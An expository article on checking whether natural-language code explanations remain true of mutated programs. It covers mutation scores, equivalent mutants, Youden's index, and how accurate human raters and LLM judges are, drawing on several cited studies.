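# Judging whether a code explanation is true of a mutated program

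## What must be decided, and how a verdict can be wrong

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does. Programmers write explanations as comments and documentation, and large language models (LLMs) write them on request. An explanation can't be run like a program, so checking whether it is right takes another method. One method borrows from mutation testing, a technique for grading software tests. It involves changing the program slightly and checking whether the explanation is still true. An explanation that captures the program's behaviour should be true of the original and false of most of the changed versions. The verdicts come from a person, a language model or a set of tests, and all three are sometimes wrong.

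### Mutants and the score

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a replaced operator or a deleted statement. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a 1971 student paper. Baldwin and Sayward (1979), in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*, list 23 kinds of change for Fortran programs. The designers of their testing system chose these changes to resemble the mistakes of a good programmer. Testers usually use mutants to grade a set of tests. They run the tests on every mutant, and if any test gives a different result than it gave on the original program, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that behave differently from the original.

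To grade an explanation, put it where the tests stood. Here is a small method with one of its mutants, from Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, where GPT-4 gave both versions the same summary:

```python
# original
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]

# mutant: only the last line differs
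    return self.heap[-1]
```

A heap of this kind is a list ordered so that the smallest element is at position 0. In Python, position -1 is the end of the list. GPT-4's summary was that the method "returns the smallest element in the heap", which is true of the original and false of the mutant. On the heap `[1, 3, 2]`, the original returns the first element, 1, and the mutant returns the last, 2. This heap is a witness input, meaning an input on which the two programs behave differently. An empty heap is not a witness input because both versions return `None`, and a heap with one element is not one because its first and last elements are the same.

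The adjudicator is whatever decides whether an explanation is true of a program. An explanation's mutation score is the share of mutants for which the adjudicator judges it false, and the score counts only if the adjudicator judges the explanation true of the original program. Without that condition, "Deletes every element of the heap" could get a perfect score, because it is false of the mutant above and of nearly any other mutant of `get_min`.

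*Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (Li and Shin, 2024) sets the procedure out as an algorithm. If the model under test judges a description consistent with the original code, the algorithm generates mutants and counts how many the model judges inconsistent with the description. Li and Shin assumed that their benchmark descriptions were correct and used the result to grade the model. The score is calculated the same way when grading explanations, so a low score alone cannot establish whether the explanation was vague or the adjudicator was poor.

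### Contradicted, unchanged or silent

An explanation can relate to a mutant in three ways. It may be false of the mutant, as "smallest element" is when `heap[0]` becomes `heap[-1]`. It may be detailed enough and still true because the behaviour it describes is unchanged. Or it may still be true only because it doesn't describe what changed. For example, "returns an element of the heap" is true of both `heap[0]` and `heap[-1]`.

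Three explanations of `get_min`, set against four mutants, show how this works out in the score.

| Change to `get_min` | "returns an element of the heap" | "returns the smallest element in the heap" | "returns the smallest element, or `None` if the heap is empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `heap[0]` to `heap[-1]` | true (silent) | false | false |
| `if not self.heap` to `if self.heap` | false | false | false |
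| `return None` to `return 0` | true (silent) | true (silent) | false |
| `heap[0]` to `heap[-0]` | true (unchanged) | true (unchanged) | true (unchanged) |
| Score over the first three mutants | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Score over all four | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

The middle explanation loses a point for leaving out the empty heap. Whether that is a fault depends on how much detail one wants from a sentence about a four-line method. The score rewards detail as well as truth, so a set of mutants that alters many edge cases will lower the scores of short but accurate explanations. A strict adjudicator could also call "returns the smallest element in the heap" false even of the original, because the original returns `None` when the heap is empty, and the explanation would then score zero. The table uses the more ordinary reading, in which a sentence covers only the inputs it is about.

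Leaving out a detail makes an explanation less informative but not false, so an explanation whose only fault is an omission should be judged "true". Language models have often treated omissions as errors. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) asked two models to find inconsistencies between code and documentation in 1,991 functions from 20 open-source projects. With standard prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 90–97% of the functions and GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%, and a substantial share of the flags only pointed out details missing from the documentation. Xu and colleagues call such a gap an "under-promise". They distinguish it from a "direct mismatch", where documentation and code conflict, and an "over-promise", where the documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks. Of the three, only direct mismatches and over-promises make an explanation false.

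### Mutants that change nothing

The last mutant in the table inserts a minus sign in front of a zero, and since -0 is 0 the program does exactly what it did before. A mutant that behaves exactly like the original on every input is an equivalent mutant. Any true statement about the behaviour of the original is true of it as well, so an adjudicator that accepts the explanation is right, and yet the score falls. That is why the fullest explanation in the table drops from 3/3 to 3/4 once the equivalent mutant counts. (Statements about method rather than behaviour are a different matter. "Reads the first position without searching" becomes false if someone replaces `self.heap[0]` with `min(self.heap)`, although the result never changes.)

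The loss can be large. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite earlier findings that equivalent mutants make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants. At 39%, a flawless explanation would score 61% even if the judge made no errors. The share also varies between programs, so scores for explanations of different programs would not be comparable.

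No general procedure can find every equivalent mutant, so there is no general way to discard them all first. Baldwin and Sayward prove this by constructing, for any two routines P1 and P2, a program that begins with a jump to P1 and has P2 unused below it. A standard mutation changes the target of a jump, so one mutant jumps to P2 instead. That mutant is equivalent to the original exactly when P1 and P2 behave alike. A procedure that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore decide whether any two routines are equivalent. Logicians had already proved that no procedure can decide this, even for primitive recursive functions (roughly, those whose loops all have a limit fixed in advance).

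One witness input proves that a mutant is not equivalent, but a long search that finds no witness does not prove that it is equivalent. The mutant may instead be "stubborn", *Cerebro*'s (2021) term for one that some rare input would still expose. Human judgement is not reliable either. *Cerebro* cites early research in which people got roughly 20% of such judgements wrong.

Partial methods exist. One compiles the original and the mutant and compares the machine code, which identifies about 30% of equivalent mutants, according to *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017). Trained classifiers do better. The best set-up Shu and colleagues tried on Java without retraining the underlying code model averaged 96% precision and 76% recall across the two classes, equivalent and non-equivalent, which implies that it found about 128 of the 249 equivalent mutants with no false alarms. Fine-tuning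 the model improved on this somewhat but still missed many equivalent mutants.

Keeping only mutants with a known witness input is more dependable. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a workflow in which engineers review only tests that have killed a mutant, so equivalent mutants never reach them. The same filter would work for grading explanations, but it would also remove stubborn mutants, which probably include some of the subtle differences that a careful explanation ought to catch.

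### Explanations with several claims

Most explanations make more than one claim, or statement that can be checked separately. For example, "Returns the smallest element, leaves the heap unchanged, and returns `None` if the heap is empty" makes three. An explanation is usually judged as a logical conjunction, so it is true if every claim is true and false if any claim is false. The mutant with `heap[-1]` contradicts only the claim about the smallest element, but the right verdict on the whole explanation is still "false".

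Under a perfect adjudicator, then, adding a true claim can raise an explanation's score but never lower it. This no longer holds when the adjudicator makes mistakes. Suppose an adjudicator checks claims one at a time and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones, independently. It will reject about 40% of explanations that consist of ten true claims, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. Longer, more informative explanations are therefore more likely to be rejected on the original program and score nothing. An adjudicator that goes by overall impression may make the opposite error and accept an explanation as true of a mutant because nine of its ten claims fit.

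Tools that check documentation by running code follow the same rule. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to break a method's documentation into separate testable behaviours and write a test for each. A single failing test can be enough to report the documentation as inconsistent with the code, if a further check confirms the failure. If every test passes, Kiecker and colleagues do not conclude that the documentation is right, because a test that would have exposed an error may be missing.

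### Four possible verdicts

An explanation is either true or false of a given program, original or mutant, and the verdict can be right or wrong either way, which gives four cases.

| | Explanation is true of the program | Explanation is false of the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Adjudicator says "true"** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Adjudicator says "false"** | false rejection | correct rejection |

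An adjudicator who judges "returns the smallest element in the heap" true of the `heap[-1]` mutant makes a false acceptance. Judging "returns an element of the heap" false of the same mutant is a false rejection. This is an easy mistake to make because the adjudicator may well have noticed that something changed.

The effect of a wrong verdict on the score depends on whether the program is the original or a mutant. On the original, a false rejection reduces a good explanation's score to zero, and a false acceptance allows a wrong explanation to be counted. On a mutant, a false acceptance removes a point the explanation should have received, while a false rejection gives a vague explanation a point for detail it does not contain.

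Youden's index (J) is the rate at which an adjudicator accepts true explanations minus the rate at which it accepts false ones. An adjudicator that accepts 90% of true explanations and 30% of false ones has a J of 0.6. A perfect adjudicator has a J of 1, and one that answers at random or always gives the same answer has a J of 0. If J is negative, the adjudicator does worse than chance, and reversing all its verdicts would improve it.

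Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for J wherever mutants outnumber originals. With nine contradicted mutants to every original, an adjudicator that always answers "false" is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar real case, in which two judges looked for rule violations that made up 8.3% of 1,000 items. The first judge had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the second had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, because it caught 76% of the violations and the first caught 57%. Measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, show whether two raters label things alike, but raters who agree can both be wrong.

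J gives both kinds of error equal weight and does not account for which program they occur on, although one false rejection on the original program penalizes an explanation far more than one false acceptance among twenty mutants. The two rates that J combines are worth reporting separately. J also matters for training, because a low value shrinks the difference in reward between good and bad explanations.

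Error rates in the literature are easy to misread because papers on inconsistencies between code and comments usually call an inconsistency the "positive" case, since that is what their tools are built to detect. Kiecker and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and *CCISolver* (2025) all do this. In those papers, a "false positive" is a false rejection, where the tool flags true documentation, and a "false negative" is a false acceptance. Recall is the share of false explanations that the tool rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are right. Khatib and colleagues use "positive" differently, for a pair of summaries from which a reader can identify the mutation.

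J stays the same whether true or false explanations count as positive. If an adjudicator accepts a share *a* of true explanations and a share *b* of false ones, J is *a* − *b*. The adjudicator then rejects 1 − *b* of the false explanations and 1 − *a* of the true ones, and the difference is again *a* − *b*. Precision can change when the classes are swapped, as Collot and colleagues point out, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows which class the paper counted as positive.

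Three kinds of adjudicator are in use. A human rater reads the explanation and the code, or compares the summaries of two versions, and decides. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the explanation and the code and gives a verdict, as when Li and Shin had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer with a single digit. For executed tests, a person or, more often now, a language model turns the explanation's claims into tests, and the results of running them on the program are evidence of whether the explanation is true. *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) calls this approach document testing.

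## Human raters: spotting a mutation from two summaries

Researchers often test automatic judges of explanations by comparing them with people, but Khatib and colleagues used human judges from the start. They asked a model to explain a program and, separately, a mutant of it in plain English, then had a person decide whether the two summaries revealed the change in behaviour. They called a pair of summaries "positive" if it revealed the change and "negative" if it did not.

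### Results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The first experiment used 12 synthetic programs, written largely by GPT-4 and edited by the researchers. The programs had four levels of complexity, from a single function to multi-threaded code, in which several sequences of instructions run at once and may change the same data. The researchers made 324 mutants by hand, each with a change to a statement, a value or a decision (a condition that controls which branch runs) at the beginning, middle or end of the program.

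GPT-4 did much worse on the more complex programs. With 81 mutants at each level, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of program | Pairs that revealed the change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single function | 62 of 81 | 76.5% |
| Single class | 27 of 81 | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 23 of 81 | 28.4% |
| Multi-threaded | 14 of 81 | 17.3% |
| All | 126 of 324 | 38.9% |

Program length made a statistically significant difference, but the kind of change and its position did not. The median program was 60 lines long among the positive pairs and 116 among the negative ones. With only three programs at each level, the effect of length is hard to separate from that of complexity, or either from the quirks of a particular program.

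For the second experiment, Khatib and colleagues took 50 human-written programs from Less Basic Python Problems and made three mutants of each. GPT-4's summaries revealed 74 of the 150 changes, or 49.3%. This is higher than the overall figure for the synthetic programs, but most of the human-written programs are single functions, so the fairer comparison is with the 76.5% in the first row of the table. The synthetic programs were probably easier for GPT-4 to summarise because it had helped to write them.

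Khatib and colleagues then gave the same 150 mutants to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about two years after the version of GPT-4 they had used. Its summaries revealed 128 of the changes, or 85.3%. Twelve of the 22 misses were changes to statements, and only four were changes to values. The researchers did not run GPT-5.2 on the multi-class and multi-threaded programs, where GPT-4 had done worst.

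In more than 48% of the pairs that revealed the change, GPT-5.2 also described the mutant as faulty, using words such as "bug" or "should be". Most of the problems have well-known solutions, and a mutant often departs from them in an obvious way. Khatib and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be recognising departures from familiar patterns without reasoning deeply about what the code does.

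### What agreement between raters measures

Two of the authors classified the 324 synthetic pairs independently. They gave the same verdict on 96.6% of them, which leaves 11 disagreements, and they settled those by discussion. Raw agreement can flatter raters, because two people who guess will often give the same answer by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

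κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their number of positive verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

The paper's kappa of 0.928 corrects the raters' observed agreement of 0.966 for chance. About 38.9% of the verdicts were positive. Two raters who assigned verdicts at random in that proportion would both say "positive" 15% of the time (0.389²) and both say "negative" 37% of the time (0.611²), so chance agreement (p_e) is about 0.525. Kappa is then (0.966 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or about 0.93. Correcting for chance matters more for GPT-5.2, where 85.3% of the verdicts were positive. Someone who always answered "positive" would match 85.3% of those labels but have a kappa of 0.

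Neither number measures whether the verdicts were correct. If both raters had counted any difference in wording as a sign of the mutation, they would have agreed just as often and made the same mistakes. The raters also belonged to the team that made the mutants, and someone who knows what changed can find a trace of it in a summary where another reader would notice nothing.

The paper also lacks verdicts on unchanged programs, since all 624 concern mutants. Language models often word two summaries of the same program differently, so a useful control would show raters two summaries of an unchanged program and count how often they report a change in behaviour. Without that count, nobody can calculate J for these raters.

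One of the two original raters gave the remaining 300 verdicts, on the human-written programs, alone, so the kappa of 0.928 doesn't cover them. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, warn that labels from a single person carry that person's biases. Khatib and colleagues reply that any bias would affect GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 equally, so the comparison between them would still hold. That assumption isn't entirely safe, because a summary is easier to mark "positive" when it explicitly mentions a bug than when it only describes different behaviour, and GPT-5.2 often mentioned bugs explicitly. But the two models are 54 verdicts apart, and only about five verdicts in each set of 150 would be in doubt if the single rater's verdicts were as debatable as those in the first experiment.

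### A changed summary and a false explanation

Khatib and colleagues' raters compared two summaries with each other, but an adjudicator calculating an explanation's mutation score has to compare the original program's explanation with the mutant's code. The two procedures can give opposite results for the same mutant, and the paper's examples of failure show how.

Some of GPT-4's summaries described only the general purpose of the code and left out the part that changed, so they fitted the original and the mutant equally well. The two procedures agree in this case. The pair is negative, and the original's explanation earns no point towards its mutation score because it is still true of the mutant.

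In other cases, GPT-4 described the mutant as if nothing had changed. One function printed customers' names with the amounts in their wallets. The mutant printed the contents of their shopping carts instead, but kept the label "Wallet: " in the output. GPT-4 still wrote that the mutant printed customers "and their wallet balances". Khatib and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to read the mutant correctly. But the same sentence is a good explanation of the original program, and it should earn the point because it is true of the original and false of the mutant.

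The procedures can also disagree the other way round. Suppose a model summarises the original `get_min` as "returns the smallest element in the heap" and summarises the mutant that returns 0 for an empty heap as "returns the smallest element, but wrongly returns 0 instead of `None` when the heap is empty". A rater can see the change from those two summaries, but the first is still true of the mutant because it doesn't cover empty heaps.

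| What the two summaries do | Do they reveal the change? | Is the original's summary false of the mutant? |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave out the part that changed | no | no |
| Both describe the original behaviour ("Wallet: ") | no | yes |
| Each correctly describes the behaviour that changed | yes | yes |
| Only the mutant's summary mentions the part that changed | yes | no |

GPT-4's 49.3% therefore measures how well GPT-4 noticed and reported changes, and is neither a mutation score nor a bound on one. To get mutation scores from the same material, someone would have to check that each original summary was true of the original program, then judge it against the mutant's code. This is harder for a person because it means reading code as well as prose.

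### How often programmers accept a false description

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how well people do a similar task. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold. The assertions here were conditions on a function's return value, so each was in effect a claim, written in Python, about the function. A language model had generated them for 26 short functions, each of which had one correct and one incorrect assertion. The 86 participants were Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, and each saw up to ten functions, each with an assertion. They were told to assume that the function was correct and decided whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately.

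They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a false acceptance rate of 51.0% and a J of about 0.23. If raters made errors at those rates on mutants, an explanation false of every mutant would get about 49% of the available points, and one true of every mutant would get about 26%.

The hardest case involved a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion amounted to this, where `ret` is the value the function returned:

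```python
assert ret == sorted([x for x in l1 if x in l2 and ret.count(x) == 1])
```

The assertion fails for the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, though it looks reasonable. The function correctly returns `[1]`, but the right-hand side of the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and produces `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

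More raters would not have helped much here, because voting removes errors that differ from person to person but strengthens an error that most people make. If 90% of programmers accept a false claim, two randomly chosen programmers will both accept it 81% of the time, and a majority vote of three will accept it about 97% of the time. On average only about 14 people judged each assertion, so the 10% is a rough figure. Participants also sometimes rejected true claims. For a function called `match_parens`, they recognised 82% of the time that the incorrect assertion was wrong but accepted the correct one only 18% of the time.

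Participants were about equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts, averaging about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Time was slightly more informative, averaging 123 seconds when participants caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

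Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail, much like a witness input for a mutant. In 14 of the 18 cases where they did this, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. They were less likely to check an assertion this way if it looked right. They relied at least partly on intuition for 12 of the 50 verdicts, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

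The figure of 51% may not carry over to explanations in prose. A dense line of Python is harder to read than a sentence, which suggests that people would do better with sentences. But sentences can be vague. Most of the assertions in the experiment came with an English comment describing them. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. No published study seems to have measured how often programmers accept a false prose explanation of a mutated program.

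The nearest evidence on prose comes from teaching. In *Autograding “Explain in Plain English” questions using NLP* (Fowler, Chen and colleagues, 2021), eight teaching assistants marked the same 100 student descriptions of short pieces of code as correct or incorrect. The study scored them against labels from two researchers, who had marked the descriptions separately and resolved their disagreements with a third. The assistants' accuracy, reweighted to represent the whole exam, ranged from 66% to 93%. The four who had half an hour of training and practice averaged 89%, and the four who had five minutes averaged 81%, although with so few people the difference could be chance. Each assistant's kappa against the researchers' labels, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, measures correctness better than agreement between two ordinary raters would.

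These results are much better than those for assertions, but the task was different. A true description could still fail, because the marking scheme rejected line-by-line accounts and ambiguous wording. Fowler and colleagues also do not separate the assistants' false acceptances from their false rejections. Students' mistakes are often easy to spot from their wording. A simple statistical grader using only words and pairs of adjacent words reached 87%, about as good as the assistants. Because it did not use the code, it would give an explanation the same verdict for the original program and every mutant, so its J on that task would be 0.

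### Labels on mutants and what they cost

A rater judging a mutant may also have to work out first whether its behaviour changed at all. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) studied this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, using Code Defenders, a game in which some students write mutants of Java classes and others write tests to kill them. In two of the student classes, players had to state whether each mutant they wrote was meant to be equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original. They were right about more than 92% of the non-equivalent mutants, but only 64% of the equivalent ones in one class and 54% in the other.

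Players could also be challenged to prove that a mutant of theirs was not equivalent. They conceded 1,000 of these challenges, but in 658 of them the mutant was not equivalent. Some players may have conceded to get back to the game, so they were probably mistaken in fewer than 66% of these cases. Straubinger and colleagues cite an older experiment in which programmers judged mutants of four Cobol programs without this incentive. The programmers misjudged 12% of the mutants that a test could kill and 33% of the equivalent ones.

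Either mistake can corrupt the labels researchers use to check other adjudicators. An expert who wrongly decides that a mutant is equivalent to the original program will also conclude that the original's explanation is true of the mutant. An LLM judge that correctly rejects the explanation will then seem wrong.

Careful labeling is slow. Straubinger and colleagues cite reports of 15 minutes per mutant for deciding equivalence, and of six person-months spent on 1,230 mutants, or about 47 minutes each at 160 working hours a month. Rating summaries is quicker but still expensive. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study in which Haque and colleagues paid experienced programmers $60 an hour to rate 420 code summaries, with at least three ratings for each.

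Participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each function and assertion. At that speed, getting mutation scores for 100 explanations by judging each against 20 mutants would take one person roughly 74 hours and cost about $4,450 at $60 an hour. Three raters would cost about $13,350. A training run that scored 10,000 explanations this way would need a hundred times as much work, so human raters can realistically only check a reward, not supply it.

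### Checking an LLM judge against the human labels

Khatib and colleagues propose using an LLM judge for the classification. The decision is binary and their two raters rarely disagreed, so they think a model could plausibly imitate the raters. They recommend first comparing the judge with human labels on a held-out subset, because otherwise it would be unclear whether a surprising result came from a bad summary or a bad judge. They have released their classifications, but as of October 2026 no published study appears to have made this comparison.

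*SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests in a programming benchmark, used an LLM judge to decide whether mutants were equivalent to the original code. The judge agreed with hand labels on 98 of 100 randomly sampled mutants. This is encouraging, but how much so depends on how many of the 100 were equivalent. The judge compared two pieces of code, with no explanation involved.

*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) reports accuracies of 86–88% on student descriptions of code for most of the automatic graders tested, which included GPT-4. These accuracies are within the teaching assistants' range, but again the code was not mutated.

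A judge that matched all of Khatib and colleagues' labels would have learned only to tell whether two summaries reveal a change. On the "Wallet: " mutant it would answer "no", as the human raters did, although the original's explanation is false of that mutant. A judge meant for mutation scores needs labels for pairs of an explanation and code, and the explanation should still be true in a fair share of those pairs.

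## An LLM judge asked yes or no about 2,400 mutants

Li and Shin asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to read a description and a program and decide whether the description matches the program, which is the same job an adjudicator has when calculating a mutation score. They didn't need human raters to label the data, because their benchmark pairs each description with a correct program, and mutating the program should make the description false. They called the method mutation-based consistency testing. It is still the most direct test of an LLM judge on mutated code, but its scores are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the two it used.

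### How the test works

The material came from HumanEval-X, which extends a set of 164 short Python tasks to C++, Java, Go, JavaScript and Rust. The descriptions say what a function should do, and typically give example inputs with their outputs. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Show the model a description and its correct program, and ask whether they are consistent.
2. Drop the pair if the model answers "inconsistent".
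3. Otherwise, mutate the program and ask the same question about the original description and each mutant.
4. Report the percentage of mutants for which the model answers "inconsistent".

The prompt told the model to answer 1 if the code "functionally and syntactically matches the description completely without any minor inconsistency" and 2 otherwise. Li and Shin capped the response at one token, so the model couldn't write out any reasoning before answering. The standard is strict, and it isn't clear what it would mean for code to match an English sentence "syntactically". (Later sections describe how a similar prompt failed on real comments and how the framing of the question affects the verdict.)

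The examples in the descriptions probably made the task easier. If a description says that `add(2, 3)` gives 5, a judge can check that case against the code. Ordinary explanations often don't include a specific case to check.

Li and Shin used four kinds of mutation to produce 38,018 mutants. They randomly chose 100 for each combination of language and kind of mutation, or 2,400 in total, and gave both models the same ones.

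### Scores by kind of mutation

| Change | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator replaced | `a + b` to `a - b` | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Literal value replaced | `10` to `9` | 20.7 | 84.0 |
| Relational operator replaced | `a < b` to `a >= b` | 25.7 | 81.5 |
| Statement deleted | one line removed | 51.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-4 gave the wrong answer for 357 of the 2,400 mutants, so it detected about 85%. GPT-3.5 detected about a third. Its scores for relational operators and deleted statements are uncertain, because a more detailed table in the paper implies 30.0 and 42.5, respectively.

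Scores also varied by programming language. GPT-4 scored 89.3 on Python and 77.8 on Java, its weakest language. GPT-3.5 was also weakest on Java, at 27.5, and did worse on longer programs. Li and Shin fitted a decision tree to the results to see which features of the input predicted a correct answer. For GPT-4, neither the kind of mutation nor the length of the code was a strong predictor.

Li and Shin interpret the 81.5 as a relative weakness in relational logic. Equivalent mutants could also be part of the reason, because a judge that answers correctly about one is marked wrong. For example, if a loop finds the largest integer in a list by running `if x > best: best = x`, changing `>` to `>=` makes it sometimes replace `best` with an equal number, which never changes the result. Li and Shin discuss ways to avoid equivalent mutants but don't report how many were in their sample.

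An overall score also depends on the mix of mutations. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which used mutants to test LLM judges of software design diagrams, warns that a judge can look better at catching subtle defects than it is if easy mutants dominate the total. Li and Shin sampled each kind of mutation equally so that none dominates, but mutants from a real project would have a different mix and therefore a different average.

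### A judge that always rejects

All the scores above are rates of rejecting mutants. Three hypothetical judges illustrate how little such a rate can show. Each evaluates 100 correct programs and 100 mutants that contradict their descriptions.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Mutants rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "inconsistent" | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Answers "inconsistent" at random 85% of the time | 15 | 85 | 0 |
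| Reads the code and is usually right | 95 | 85 | 0.80 |

The first judge detects every mutant without reading anything. Step 2 of the algorithm keeps it from getting a score, because a judge that rejects every correct program has no pairs left to mutate. But step 2 doesn't exclude the second judge, which accepts 15 correct programs by luck, then rejects about 85% of their mutants and gets the same score as the third judge.

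Readers could identify the random judge from the number of pairs dropped at step 2, but Li and Shin don't report it. GPT-4's 357 errors are out of the full 2,400 mutants, and both models answered questions about the same mutants, so the filter seems to have removed nothing from the sample. Perhaps both models accepted every correct program, or Li and Shin took mutants only from pairs that both models had accepted, or they skipped the filter. The false rejection rate remains unknown, so nobody can calculate J from the published scores. Li and Shin's *Replication Package* is public, and the missing rate may be recoverable if the files include the models' answers on the unmutated programs.

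Some judges in practice reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. In one set of 222 checkers, between 68 and 75, depending on the experimental condition, rejected all work, good or bad, and accounted for more than 93% of the set's false rejections.

A yes-or-no answer can also be right for the wrong reason. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) gave a recent coding model 100 cases of C code, each with a fault that stops some configurations from compiling. The model found the intended fault in 94 cases and reported a different problem in five others. If it had only been asked whether the code had a fault, it would have scored 99. The study cautions that even the 94% does not measure accuracy, because it included no fault-free code.

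### One example in the prompt

Li and Shin also tested GPT-3.5 with a worked example added to the prompt. Its average score rose from 33.0 to 85.2, about the same as GPT-4's score without an example.

The example was a function meant to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The code multiplied the two numbers instead of subtracting one from the other. The prompt included a description of the mismatch and the corrected code, and ended with the correct answer, 2, meaning "inconsistent". That was also the expected answer for every mutant in the test. The example may have taught GPT-3.5 what kind of discrepancy to look for, or only made it more likely to answer 2.

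J would respond very differently to these two effects. Suppose GPT-3.5 originally rejected 5% of correct programs. It accepted 67% of the mutants, so its J would have been 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28. After seeing the example, it accepted 15% of the mutants. If it still rejected 5% of correct programs, its J rose to 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. But if it now rejected 57% of them, its J stayed at 0.43 − 0.15 = 0.28, and the example did not improve its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

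The detailed results give some support to the explanation that the example made the model more inclined to answer no. Scores rose for all 24 combinations of mutation and language, by between 26 and 68 points. The example showed a wrong arithmetic operator, yet scores rose more for literal values (62 points on average) than for arithmetic operators (51). In Rust, GPT-3.5 went from missing more than half of the 200 arithmetic and literal mutants to rejecting every one, which would be a very large improvement in code reading from one example. Still, a model that understood the instructions better might also improve everywhere. Testing the same prompt on correct programs would have distinguished between these explanations, and adding a second example in which the code matched its description might have done so too.

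### Newer models, with both error rates

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran a very similar test that also included correct programs. They took more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, including HumanEval, and paired each task description with a correct program and a buggy one. Many of the bugs resemble mutations, such as a wrong operator, a wrong value or a missing step. The paper uses "false positive" to mean a false acceptance, unlike most papers on code comments.

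Five models judged each program under three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. The longest asked for a yes or no, followed, if the answer was no, by an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results on HumanEval, with J calculated from the two error rates:

| Model | False acceptance, short prompt | False rejection, short prompt | J | False acceptance, long prompt | False rejection, long prompt | J |
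|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 0.0% | 73.2% | 0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 0.6% | 36.0% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 0.66 | 5.5% | 34.1% | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 35.9% | 0.57 | 4.9% | 48.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 0.26 | 6.1% | 84.1% | 0.10 |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o detected 100% of the buggy programs, up from 97.6%, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct ones. A test using only buggy programs would have missed these false rejections. All five models had fewer false acceptances, more false rejections and a lower J with the longer prompt.

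With a false rejection rate of 26%, even the short prompt would give about a quarter of good explanations a mutation score of zero. False rejections were more common still on MBPP, another of the benchmarks, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% of correct programs with the short prompt. Some of these rejections may be defensible because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a description can allow more than one reading, and a benchmark's official solution follows only one.

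The models' explanations for their false rejections were often weak. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these explanations: 48% claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain. Even when GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, it described the symptom correctly 98% of the time but identified the type of bug correctly only 59% of the time.

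Jin and Chen got much better results by running code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They reversed the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or introduced a failure. On HumanEval, this cut GPT-4o's false rejections from 70.7% to 23.2% and raised its false acceptances from 0% to 1.8%, so J rose from 0.29 to 0.75. These figures depend partly on the benchmark's own tests, which a newly written explanation wouldn't have.

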